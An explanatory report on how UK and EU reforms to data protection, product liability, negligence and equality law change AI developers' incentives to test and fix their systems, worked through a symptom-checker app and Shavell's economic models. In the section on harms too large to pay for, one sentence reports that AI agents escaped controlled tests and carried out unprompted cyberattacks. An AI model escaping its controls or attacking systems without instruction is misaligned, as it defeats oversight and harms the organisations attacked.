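# How reforms to data protection, liability and equality law change AI developers' incentives to make their systems safe

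## The laws involved and the safety work they affect

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide how thoroughly to test them, what records to keep of their use and which faults to fix. In the UK and the European Union (EU), four bodies of law affect those decisions. Data protection law governs the use of information about people. Strict product liability and the law of negligence determine when an injured person can make a company pay, and equality law forbids discrimination. Legislators and judges made nearly all of this law before AI was a common product. Both jurisdictions are now rewriting parts of it, and because the laws overlap, a reform to one can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of another on safety.

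Suppose a company sells an app in the UK and the EU that asks people about their symptoms and advises them to rest, see a doctor or go to hospital. A woman with a serious illness types in her symptoms, and the app advises rest. By the time a doctor sees her, she has suffered lasting damage. The app misses this illness more often in some ethnic groups, including hers, than in others.

She could seek compensation for the injury under liability law, but the law that applies depends on where she lives. In an EU country, she could rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) if the company released the app after the new rules began to apply. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under it, she would not have to show that the company was careless. In England she probably would, because lawyers doubt that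 the equivalent UK statute covers downloaded apps.

The app's unequal error rate can be unlawful under equality law, but it does not by itself create liability under the directive. The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or breaches of privacy alone. So another patient from the same ethnic group, whom the app happened to advise correctly, has no claim under the directive, even though the company sold her a less reliable service than it sold to patients from other groups.

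To find the difference, the company has to compare the app's advice with what was actually wrong with people in each group. This requires records of illness and ethnicity, and data protection law limits which of those records the company may use for testing and how long it may keep them.

The company in this story is the developer, the firm that builds an AI system. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system on or for other people, such as a doctors' surgery that requires patients to use the app before booking an appointment. A company that offers its own app directly to the public is both a developer and a deployer.

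### Testing, logging and mitigating harm

From here on, "safety work" means testing a system, logging what it does, and mitigation, which is preventing or reducing the harm it causes. For the app, testing means running it on past cases with known diagnoses and counting the illnesses it misses, overall and for each group. Logging means recording what each user typed, what the app advised and which version was running. Mitigation covers anything that makes a miss rarer or less harmful, such as retraining the system, sending doubtful cases to a nurse, or withdrawing the app until it is fixed.

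These activities support one another. Tests can reveal faults before release, and logs can reveal faults missed in testing, but neither helps patients until someone acts on what was found. The law treats the activities quite differently, though. Logs are useful evidence for an injured patient and may help the developer defend itself, but they also contain sensitive personal data that a regulator may want deleted.

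All of this costs the developer money, while much of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that never had to pay for injuries would still have some reason to test, since a reputation for missing serious illness hurts sales, but less reason than its patients would like. A useful measure of this gap is the share of harm paid, *q*, which is the fraction of the harm it causes that a developer expects to pay for. *q* is close to zero if patients rarely win claims, and would be one if every injured patient recovered the full loss. Much of liability reform amounts to raising or lowering *q*.

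### What each law requires and who enforces it

Data protection law in the UK rests mainly on the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation needs a lawful reason to use personal data, and a further one for special category data, which gets extra protection and includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. The app's developer handles health data about every user, and needs a second type, such as ethnicity, to test whether the app makes more errors for some groups than others. The storage limitation rule lets it keep data in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires, so the possibility that logs might be useful one day is a poor reason to keep them for years. Special rules also cover automated decision-making, which means decisions about people taken without meaningful human involvement. These matter when a surgery lets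 the app alone determine who sees a doctor. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces UK data protection law, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national data protection authorities enforce the EU's own GDPR. Individuals can also sue.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm from a defective product, whether or not the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, whatever an individual user hoped for or the developer intended. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which can be very hard with AI. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, observed in *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for its review of the subject, that AI can be opaque even to its own developers, and that when a system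 adapts, it is harder to say what safety people were entitled to expect.

Legislators can make the claimant's task easier in two main ways. They can provide for disclosure of evidence, where a court orders a party to hand over relevant documents or data, such as the app's test results. They can also create a presumption, a rule that a court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. For example, a court might presume that the app was defective because the developer refused to disclose its tests. Developers can use the development risks defence if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

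Strict liability depends on injured people bringing claims, because no inspector enforces it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) describes the EU regime as wholly civil, with no rules on which products may go on sale. (Those rules are in product safety regulation, which will often treat a symptom checker as a medical device, and in the EU's AI Act.) A developer is therefore held liable only if injured people find out what happened, can afford to claim and can prove their case, and each of these conditions lowers *q*.

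Under fault-based liability, a defendant must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care or broke another duty. The main example in English law is negligence. The patient would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty (for example, by skipping a test that a competent developer would have run) and that the breach caused her injury. Claimants again enforce the law through the courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on AI harms until 13 February 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce's draft statement treats contract as the likely first means of allocating responsibility for AI. Where no contract does so, the draft treats negligence as the main framework, with duties that may fall on developers, deployers and professionals.

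For physical harm, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 supplements negligence with strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains. The taskforce reads the Act as covering a fridge with built-in computer vision but not AI supplied as pure software, a point that APIL, the association of personal injury lawyers, has raised with a commission on health AI. This reading does not bind courts. If it is correct, the same software could attract strict liability inside a bedside monitor but not on a patient's phone, even if it is equally dangerous in both.

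Equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which means applying a rule to everyone that puts a protected group at a disadvantage and cannot be justified. The app applies one method to all its users, and nobody designed it to treat any group worse. If its errors still fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, whoever provides the service has to justify that, for instance by showing that no method with a smaller disparity was reasonably available. The Equality Act 2010 governs this in Great Britain. Individuals can sue under it, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate. EU countries have their own statutes and equality bodies, and a 2000 directive sets a minimum standard on race.

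"Whoever provides the service" will often be the surgery and not the firm that built the app. A parliamentary inquiry by MPs and peers found this to be a general weakness of UK law on AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law patchy and notes that many regulators each handle some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. It also objects that large developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. The recommendations are advice and not government policy, but the complaint about misplaced responsibility is serious because a surgery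 cannot retrain the app.

### How the UK came to hold EU law, and what it can now change

The UK was an EU member when it acquired most of these rules. The EU adopted its first product liability directive in 1985, and Parliament implemented it in England, Wales and Scotland through Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, with a matching order for Northern Ireland. The EU's GDPR took effect in the UK in May 2018. Equality law has both domestic and EU origins. Parliament banned indirect race discrimination in 1976 and later extended the ban to meet EU directives. UK judges developed negligence law case by case, and leaving the EU hardly affected it.

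When the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the UK kept the rules it had inherited from the EU as domestic law, and the GDPR became the UK GDPR. Parliament could now amend the 1987 Act or the data protection rules without the EU's agreement, and UK courts no longer had to follow new rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. But improvements the EU made to its own rules no longer applied in the UK automatically.

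The EU replaced its 1985 product liability directive with a new one that expressly counts software as a product. The new directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states two years to adapt, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products released after 8 December 2026, a date moved forward by one day in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act in July 2025, but it deals with product safety and, as Baker McKenzie pointed out, contains no specific proposals for reforming strict liability.

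Within the UK, the EU's replacement for the 1985 Product Liability Directive applies only in Northern Ireland. Certain EU product rules, including the 1985 directive, still apply there under the Windsor Framework, the agreement between the UK and the EU on Northern Ireland's trade. Article 13(3) of the agreement extends this to the replacement, as the Northern Ireland Assembly's Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee set out. A patient in Belfast who is harmed by an app could soon have a strict liability claim, while a patient in Liverpool harmed by the same app could claim only in negligence.

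The UK's new freedom is also limited for a developer that sells in both the UK and the EU, because the company must obey the EU's GDPR for its EU users whatever Parliament decides. Unless it builds separate versions of the app, the stricter rules will tend to shape the version it sells in both markets.

### A timeline of the reforms

The most recent UK initiative was a single bullet point in the 166-page budget document of October 2026. Martin (2026) picked it out in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*.

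| Date | Where | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | EU | The European Commission proposes a new product liability directive and a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims |
| 23 October 2024 | EU | The Parliament and Council sign the product liability directive |
| February 2025 | EU | The Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive |
| 19 June 2025 | UK | The Data (Use and Access) Act, which amends data protection law, receives Royal Assent |
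| 31 July 2025 | UK | The Law Commission launches its review of product liability |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | The Commission proposes a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR |
| 5 February 2026 | UK | The main data protection changes in the 2025 Act take effect |
| 14 September 2026 | UK | The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill |
| 8 October 2026 | UK | The Law Commission publishes provisional proposals on product liability |
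| 28 October 2026 | UK | The government promises to consult in 2027 on liability for cyber breaches |
| 9 December 2026 | EU and Northern Ireland | The deadline for national laws that carry out the product liability directive |
| 14 January 2027 | UK | The Law Commission's consultation closes |

### Reforms that pull in different directions

Within nine months in 2026, the UK loosened its data protection law and received proposals to tighten its product liability law. Government guidance on the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* calls the new framework for automated decisions "more permissive". Organisations may leave significant decisions to software in more circumstances than before, as long as they tell people, let them challenge the decision and provide a human to reconsider it. The rules remain stricter where a decision uses health data. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposals,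 published in October, would bring software and AI systems within strict liability and help claimants who face exceptional difficulty in proving a defect.

The data and liability reforms could each help safety in some ways and harm it in others. The 2025 Act also clarifies that scientific research can include commercial research, and lets researchers ask people for consent to a broad area of study. If the app's developer can use those provisions to assemble better test cases, looser data protection law makes testing cheaper. Stricter liability could make a developer wary of keeping logs that a claimant might later use in court.

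Two laws are complements if each makes the other more effective, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. Permission to test on ethnicity data and a duty to pay for missed diagnoses look like complements, because the duty gives the developer a reason to look for the fault and the permission gives it the means. A requirement that a clinician check the app's advice is closer to a substitute for strict liability, because both guard against some of the same errors. Relaxing that requirement is therefore less worrying if the developer has to pay for the harm from errors that nobody catches.

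In Great Britain, the looser data protection rules are already in force, but product liability law has not yet been reformed. The Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations on product liability in late 2027, and only an Act of Parliament can put them into effect. Developers there will therefore work for at least a year, and probably much longer, under data protection law revised in 2025 and a product liability statute from 1987.

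## Working out what a developer gains from safety work

A developer that pays for only part of the harm it causes can find safety work unprofitable even when the benefit to society exceeds the cost. The symptom app shows how, with figures invented for easy arithmetic. Untested, the app causes 20 injuries a year, each doing £50,000 of harm, for a total of £1 million. Testing the app and fixing its faults costs £300,000 a year and cuts the injuries to 8, leaving £400,000 of harm. The work prevents £600,000 of harm for £300,000, so society gains £300,000 a year.

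The developer's own calculation depends on *q*, the share of harm paid. It gains from the safety work if

*q* × harm avoided > cost of safety work

Here the left-hand side is *q* × £600,000, so the developer breaks even when *q* is 0.5. If *q* is lower, it saves money by leaving the app as it is and paying the claims it receives.

| Share of harm paid (*q*) | Developer's yearly cost without safety work | Developer's yearly cost with safety work |
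|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £200,000 | £380,000 |
| 0.5 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| 0.8 | £800,000 | £620,000 |
| 1 | £1,000,000 | £700,000 |

Liability reform mostly changes *q*, while data protection reform mostly changes what the work costs and how much harm it avoids. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the developer breaks even on safety work at 0.5. A liability reform that raises *q* to 0.4 would not be enough on its own to make the work worthwhile. Nor would a data protection reform that cuts the cost of testing and fixing to £210,000, because it lowers the break-even point to 0.35, which is still above 0.3. With both reforms, the developer gains from doing the work, because *q* is 0.4 and the break-even point is 0.35.

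In practice, a developer can do more or less safety work, so the effect of a reform is usually more gradual than this. A developer will keep testing until another pound spent on testing saves it only a pound in compensation. If it pays compensation for only a quarter of the harm it causes, it will stop when another pound of testing would still prevent £4 of harm.

### Strict and fault-based liability compared

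The standard economic comparison of the two kinds of liability is Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It assumes that litigation costs nothing and that courts can tell exactly how careful a defendant was. Under those assumptions, both rules lead sellers to take proper care, though in different ways.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every injury. With *q* at one, it pays £1 million if it skips the safety work and £700,000 if it does the work, of which £300,000 is for the work and £400,000 is for the 8 remaining injuries. Under negligence, a court asks whether a reasonable developer would have done the work. English judges do not run a formal calculation, but they do weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, and spending £300,000 to avoid £600,000 of serious injury looks reasonable. A developer that skips the work is therefore careless and pays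 £1 million, while one that does the work pays £300,000 for it and owes nothing for the 8 remaining injuries.

Negligence therefore gives the developer a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because taking care removes all of the liability rather than part of it. The developer would do the safety work at any *q* above 0.3 under negligence, compared with 0.5 under strict liability.

That advantage is fragile, partly because a negligence claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. Testing would have prevented only 12 of the 20 injuries. If a court could identify those 12 patients, the careless developer would owe compensation only to them, and the break-even point would go back up to 0.5. If nobody can tell which 12 they are, each of the 20 can argue that testing would probably have prevented her injury, since 12 in 20 is more than half and English civil courts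 decide on the balance of probabilities. Those courts are wary of bare statistics, however. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement treats causation and evidence as central to AI disputes.

A bigger difficulty is that *q* is probably lower under negligence, because the claimant has to show what the developer should have done differently. If 60% of the harm led to payment under strict liability and only 25% under negligence, the developer would do the safety work under strict liability but not under negligence, even though negligence has the lower threshold.

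Negligence and strict liability also affect sales differently. Suppose the tested app has 200,000 users a year, so that the remaining £400,000 of harm averages £2 per user, and each user costs the developer £10 to serve. Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for the remaining harm, and competition pushes the price down to £10. Someone who values the app at £11 will use it, even though her use costs £12 once the expected harm is counted. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that harm, so the price rises to £12 and she doesn't use the app. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers who owe nothing for the accidents they still cause will charge too little, carry too many passengers and hit too many pedestrians.

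The problem is smaller when the people at risk are also the customers. A user who knew about the £2 of expected harm would add it to the price and buy the right amount under either rule. Negligence leads to too many sales if users underestimate the risk, or if the buyer and the victim are different people, as when a surgery chooses the app and its patients suffer the missed diagnoses. Strict liability corrects for users' mistakes about risk only when money can compensate for the loss, which it cannot do for someone who dies.

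Strict liability also has drawbacks here. Some users would have ignored their symptoms without the app, and the developer may receive little of the benefit of catching their illnesses early. Making it pay for all the harm could therefore discourage use that does more good than harm. Users also affect the risk, for example by typing in symptoms carelessly or ignoring advice to come back if their symptoms get worse. A defence of contributory negligence, which penalises careless victims, can make users take care, but it does not make careful users limit how much they rely on the app. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm can get both sides' behaviour exactly right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

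### Why *q* is often well below one

In Shavell's basic comparison, every injured person with a good claim collects, but in practice many do not. Of the 20 people the untested app injures each year, perhaps 14 find out that its advice played a part in their injury, 10 of those bring a claim and 6 win in full. These figures are also invented, but they show how *q* can fall to 0.3 when a moderate share of people drop out at each stage. The developer then expects to pay £300,000 a year without safety work and £120,000 with it. The saving of £180,000 does not justify the £300,000 that the safety work costs.

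The first obstacle to a claim is finding out that AI contributed to the harm. A patient whom the app told to rest may put her worsening condition down to bad luck, and may not know that software was involved if a receptionist passed on the advice. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE said that nobody can seek redress for an AI harm without knowing that AI was used. She said that people have a right to information about fully automated decisions, but no equivalent right when AI feeds into a process that also includes a human. She added that police use of facial recognition had led to only one court case, which she attributed to the time and expense of going to court rather than to a lack of police use.

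The claimant also needs evidence of what the app advised, which version was running and how a better app would have performed, and the developer holds most of it. Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing if the loss is small. A missed infection that costs someone a fortnight's wages will rarely justify hiring a lawyer. If a fault costs 2,000 people £300 each, the total harm is the same £600,000 that the safety work prevents in the main example, but *q* may be close to zero.

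Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 would compensate two more of the 20 injured patients but, if the safety work is all or nothing, would prevent no injuries. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would prevent 12 injuries. So a reform can compensate more patients without making the system safer, and counting successful claims will not show whether safety has improved.

*q* is also an expectation, so developers have to guess how courts will treat cases that hardly anyone has brought. A company that has never faced a claim may act as if *q* were zero regardless of the statute, while another may overreact to a single alarming case. Legal costs also matter, because a developer that spends £40,000 defending each claim has a reason to prevent injuries even if it usually wins.

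### Developers too poor to pay

A patient can discover the error, sue and win, and still not be paid if the company lacks the money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from that of injurers who are never caught. Earlier writers often treated the two as one, but they need different remedies. If only half of victims ever sue, doubling the damages could restore the incentive to take care, but it would not affect a company that already cannot pay.

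*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets weaken the incentive to avoid causing harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. He will take too little care and will take up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose an app developer has total assets of £600,000, and every injured patient claims, wins and wants the money at once. Under strict liability, if the company skips the safety work, it faces £1 million in claims and loses everything. If it does the work, it spends £300,000 and has £300,000 left to meet £400,000 in claims, so it still loses everything and its owners gain nothing from making the app safer. The work pays only if the company has more than £700,000. Under negligence, the work pays if the company has more than £300,000, because a careful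 company owes no compensation. This fits Shavell's general result that a lack of assets does less to weaken care under negligence than under strict liability.

The size of the difference depends on whether care takes money or only effort. Shavell's model treats it as effort, which uses up none of the injurer's money. Testing does cost money, and when a company is heading into insolvency, some of that money would otherwise have gone to its creditors. That is why the company with £600,000 is indifferent to the safety work rather than opposed to it. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) examines Shavell's assumption and finds that whether care costs money changes how the two rules affect a company that cannot pay in full.

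Liability insurance may not solve the problem, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Shavell found that a risk-averse injurer will buy no cover if its assets are low enough, and a risk-neutral one will buy none whenever its assets are less than the harm it might cause.

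When a developer does insure, its incentive to make the system safe depends on whether the insurer can verify the safety work. An insurer that could might charge the app's developer £1 million a year without the work and £400,000 with it. The developer would then save £600,000 by spending £300,000, as it would if it paid for all the harm itself. If the insurer cannot verify the work, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to test. Insurers can protect themselves by covering only part of the loss, which leaves the developer some incentive to test.

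An insurer can observe some kinds of safety work more easily than others. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check cheaply, with how well a power company trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer could require the app to pass a fixed set of test cases, which is like checking for a device. It would be harder to verify whether the developer's staff searched hard for faults that nobody had thought of, which is more like checking the quality of training.

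For the same reason, compulsory insurance could make developers either more or less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they cannot. He also considered requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, which can exclude some that ought to operate. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Its owner might gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate but fail a $2 million asset test. Many small AI developers would be in the same position.

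### Contracts that pass liability to deployers

A developer that can afford to compensate patients may still be able to pass the expense to someone else. When a surgery buys the app, the contract might require the surgery to reimburse the developer for any compensation paid to patients, or might cap what the surgery can recover from the developer if patients sue the surgery. These terms don't bind the patients, who are not parties to the contract, but they affect who ends up paying.

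Suppose patients recover 80% of their losses. If the developer paid all of this compensation, the safety work would be worthwhile for it. If contracts pass three-quarters of the bill to surgeries, the developer pays for only 20% of the harm (*q* = 0.2) and skips the work. Patients still recover 80% of their losses, but 12 more of them are injured each year. The surgeries have a strong reason to prevent those injuries, but they can do little except have a nurse check the app's advice or cancel the subscription.

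The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to such transfers of liability in September 2026. One witness, the barrister Louise Hooper, had told the committee in December 2025 that businesses are left to agree the terms of their contracts with each other. She objected that very large companies can tell deployers, "You will pay out for what we get wrong." Her evidence identifies this risk but includes no figures for how often suppliers impose such terms.

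On Shavell's analysis, the contract makes no difference to the developer's incentive if buyers know the risk of each seller's product. A surgery that has to take on £600,000 of expected liability should then pay £600,000 less for the app, and the developer could charge more by making the app safer. This does not hold if buyers know only the average risk. In Shavell's restaurant example, a clean kitchen cannot charge more for its meals if diners cannot tell which kitchens are clean. A surgery comparing symptom checkers is in much the same position unless developers publish comparable miss rates. Large developers can also offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

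Some transfers make sense. If a surgery uses the app on small children against the developer's instructions, the surgery is the one that can prevent the harm. The committee's proposed due diligence duties allow for this. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the duties would vary with each company's role in the supply chain and the gravity of the risk. Rijo reported that the committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for defining them.

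However, a due diligence duty would not by itself cancel a reimbursement clause. If Parliament made developers liable but let them recover the money from deployers, contracts could undo much of the reform. A law meant to raise the developer's *q* therefore has to address both whom the patient can sue and who may be made to reimburse the developer.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

Hooper also warned the committee that US insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. She feared that taxpayers would end up paying if uninsured developers passed their liability to their customers, including public bodies.

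The exclusions have since spread, at least on paper. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced new exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The version that matters most to the app's developer removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy covering products a company has sold. All three are limited to generative AI, so they could apply to a symptom checker built on a chatbot but not to one that uses older statistical methods.

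The insurer Berkley had gone further in 2025 with what it called an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors' decisions. The exclusion applies to the use or development of AI generally, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers were filing with state regulators to use the ISO wording, and she expected rapid adoption. But she thought some insurers would cover the risk for a higher premium, since broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, argued that without exclusions some underwriters would refuse to insure these businesses at all.

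The UK insurance market may be moving in the opposite direction to the US market. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were replacing implied AI cover with explicit cover in their main commercial policies, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions.

The effect of an exclusion on safety depends on who loses the cover. A wealthy developer whose insurer never checked its testing now has a stronger reason to test, because its own money is at stake. A small developer may become unable to pay, in which case the exclusion lowers *q*. A surgery that has promised to reimburse the developer may find that its own policy excludes the claim. The patient then depends on two uninsured businesses, neither of which has both the means to fix the app and enough money at stake to make fixing it worthwhile.

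Disputes over what an exclusion covers could reduce *q* further by delaying payment. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is a development of an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Brokers earn their living by arranging cover, which gives them a reason to dislike exclusions, but the symptom app supports Studer's point. When a patient types in a vague description, the app advises rest and a nurse agrees, it is hard to say whether the injury arose from AI.

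Insurers have little experience from which to price any of this. Doyle described claims so far as very limited. Insurance Journal cites a study by Gallagher, another broker, that found a 137% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2024 to 2025. The categories it lists are patents (11.9% of cases), copyright (11.2%) and "personal injury" (10.2%), which here means harms such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data. This rise is therefore poor evidence that people physically injured by AI have become more likely to win compensation.

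### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out reasons other than liability to make a product safe, the most obvious being reputation. A well-known developer might test thoroughly to protect its reputation even if nobody could sue it. If a poor safety record would cost the app's developer £120,000 a year in lost sales, the safety work has to save it only £180,000 in compensation, and the break-even *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

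But reputation depends on information, as it does for Shavell's restaurants. A patient who never connects her injury to the app will neither sue nor leave a bad review. So reputation is weakest for the hidden errors that liability also misses, and works best for dramatic failures that make the news. Lawsuits and published test results can strengthen it by revealing which products are worse.

Regulators' fines fill some of the gap because they do not depend on victims coming forward. A 2% yearly chance of a £3 million fine costs the developer £60,000 on average. If safety work removes that risk, the break-even *q* falls to 0.4. Fines can also discourage safety work. If the developer risks the same penalty for keeping the patient records it needs for testing, the work effectively costs £360,000 and the break-even *q* rises to 0.6. The effect of a fine therefore depends on which conduct it punishes,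 and one can tell little about that from a large maximum penalty in a data protection statute.

Competition to release first encourages developers to test less. Suppose the safety work delays a new version and so loses the developer £150,000 in profit. The private cost of the work is then £450,000, and *q* has to reach 0.75 for the work to be profitable. If the delay costs more than £300,000, even a developer that pays for all the harm will skip the work. But much of the lost profit may go to a rival that releases sooner, which is not a loss to society, so the work may still be worth doing. Delay does harm society if patients have to wait for a useful app.

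Liability helps here if it also applies to rivals, because being first is worth less to a company that has to pay for the resulting injuries. It helps less if the rival is a small company without the assets to pay damages. Requiring every developer to complete the same tests before release would remove the advantage of skipping them. This is one argument for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' recommendation that high-risk systems need prior approval.

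The formula is least useful for harms too large for any company to pay for. Shavell's example was a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. An AI company might supply the model underneath thousands of apps, and one faulty update could then injure people everywhere at once. An AI system might also do something nobody intended. According to Saini, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents escaped controlled tests and carried out cyberattacks on companies without being instructed to.

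If a disaster that would cause £10 billion of harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is £10 million a year. A company with £500 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it counts only £500,000 of the expected harm, and *q* cannot exceed 0.05 however generous the law is to claimants. Better rules on evidence would barely affect its decisions. Insurers may not fill the gap either, because one event could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Doyle said that Marsh was still trying to understand how AI risks aggregate.

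Shavell suggested several remedies for companies that cannot pay, including criminal penalties and making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. Parent liability would stop a wealthy group from avoiding liability by putting its riskiest product into a company with few assets, but it would not help if the harm exceeded the wealth of the whole group. He also considered direct safety regulation, which can work even when the company cannot pay but depends on the regulator's ability to write good rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found weaknesses in both liability and regulation in the UK. In November its MPs listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including inadequate liability and redress and the lack of powers to see models before release and to restrict or halt their deployment.

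## What EU liability law makes a developer pay for

The EU's new product liability directive should raise *q* for physical injuries, because it makes claims over AI easier to bring and to prove. It doesn't cover people whose only harm is financial loss or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped some of them but withdrew it in 2025, and members of the European Parliament are arguing about whether to bring it back.

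Suppose the patient whose illness the symptom app missed lives in Germany, where the developer releases the app in January 2027. Her strict liability claim would rest on the German act that implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Judges would read that act in light of the directive's articles and its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front that explain what the articles are for. The recitals, set out in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), guide interpretation but create no rights on their own.

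### Software as a product

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Article 4 of the directive settles this by including software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, the app is a product whether it runs on the patient's phone or on the developer's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers free products supplied in the course of business, so the developer cannot avoid liability by giving the app away.

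Information, however, is not a product, and the recital gives e-books and media files as examples. The app's developer might argue that its text output is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. But unlike a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, the app bases its advice on what each user types, and the recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". The developer's argument therefore looks weak, though no court has yet had the chance to rule on it under the new rules.

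The 1985 directive still governs products released before 9 December 2026, but an update can bring an older app under the new rules if it is a substantial modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the app's performance, purpose or type, was not foreseen in the developer's original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Adding a feature that assesses photographs of moles would probably qualify, and under recital 40 so could a change that results from the system's own continuous learning.

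Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in return and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Companies that build on exempt software are still liable for their own products, so if the app relies on a free model from a university group and the model is at fault, the patient can claim against the app's developer but not the group. Some AI companies publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) under licences that restrict what people may do with them. Such a model may not be exempt, since recital 14 describes open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute.

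The patient can sue the app's developer or the maker of a defective component, such as a company that licensed an AI model to the developer, and each can be liable for the whole sum. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A company that sells someone else's system under its own name counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

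A surgery that only uses the app is not liable under the directive. It becomes liable if it puts its own name on the app, or substantially modifies it outside the developer's control and puts the new version into use. This mostly places liability on the companies that can change the software, and the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted those companies to bear more of it.

### Harm and defect

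The developer must compensate for all financial losses from an injury, such as medical bills and lost earnings. National law decides whether the injured person also receives money for pain and suffering. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, the new rules abolish the €500 threshold for property damage and remove caps on liability for personal injury. Caps could have mattered a great deal for AI because one bad update can injure users in many countries at once.

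To win, the patient has to show that the app was defective, meaning less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning. A start-screen notice that the app "may miss serious conditions" would not be enough to protect the developer, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the developer could not excuse itself by saying that the system had behaved unexpectedly.

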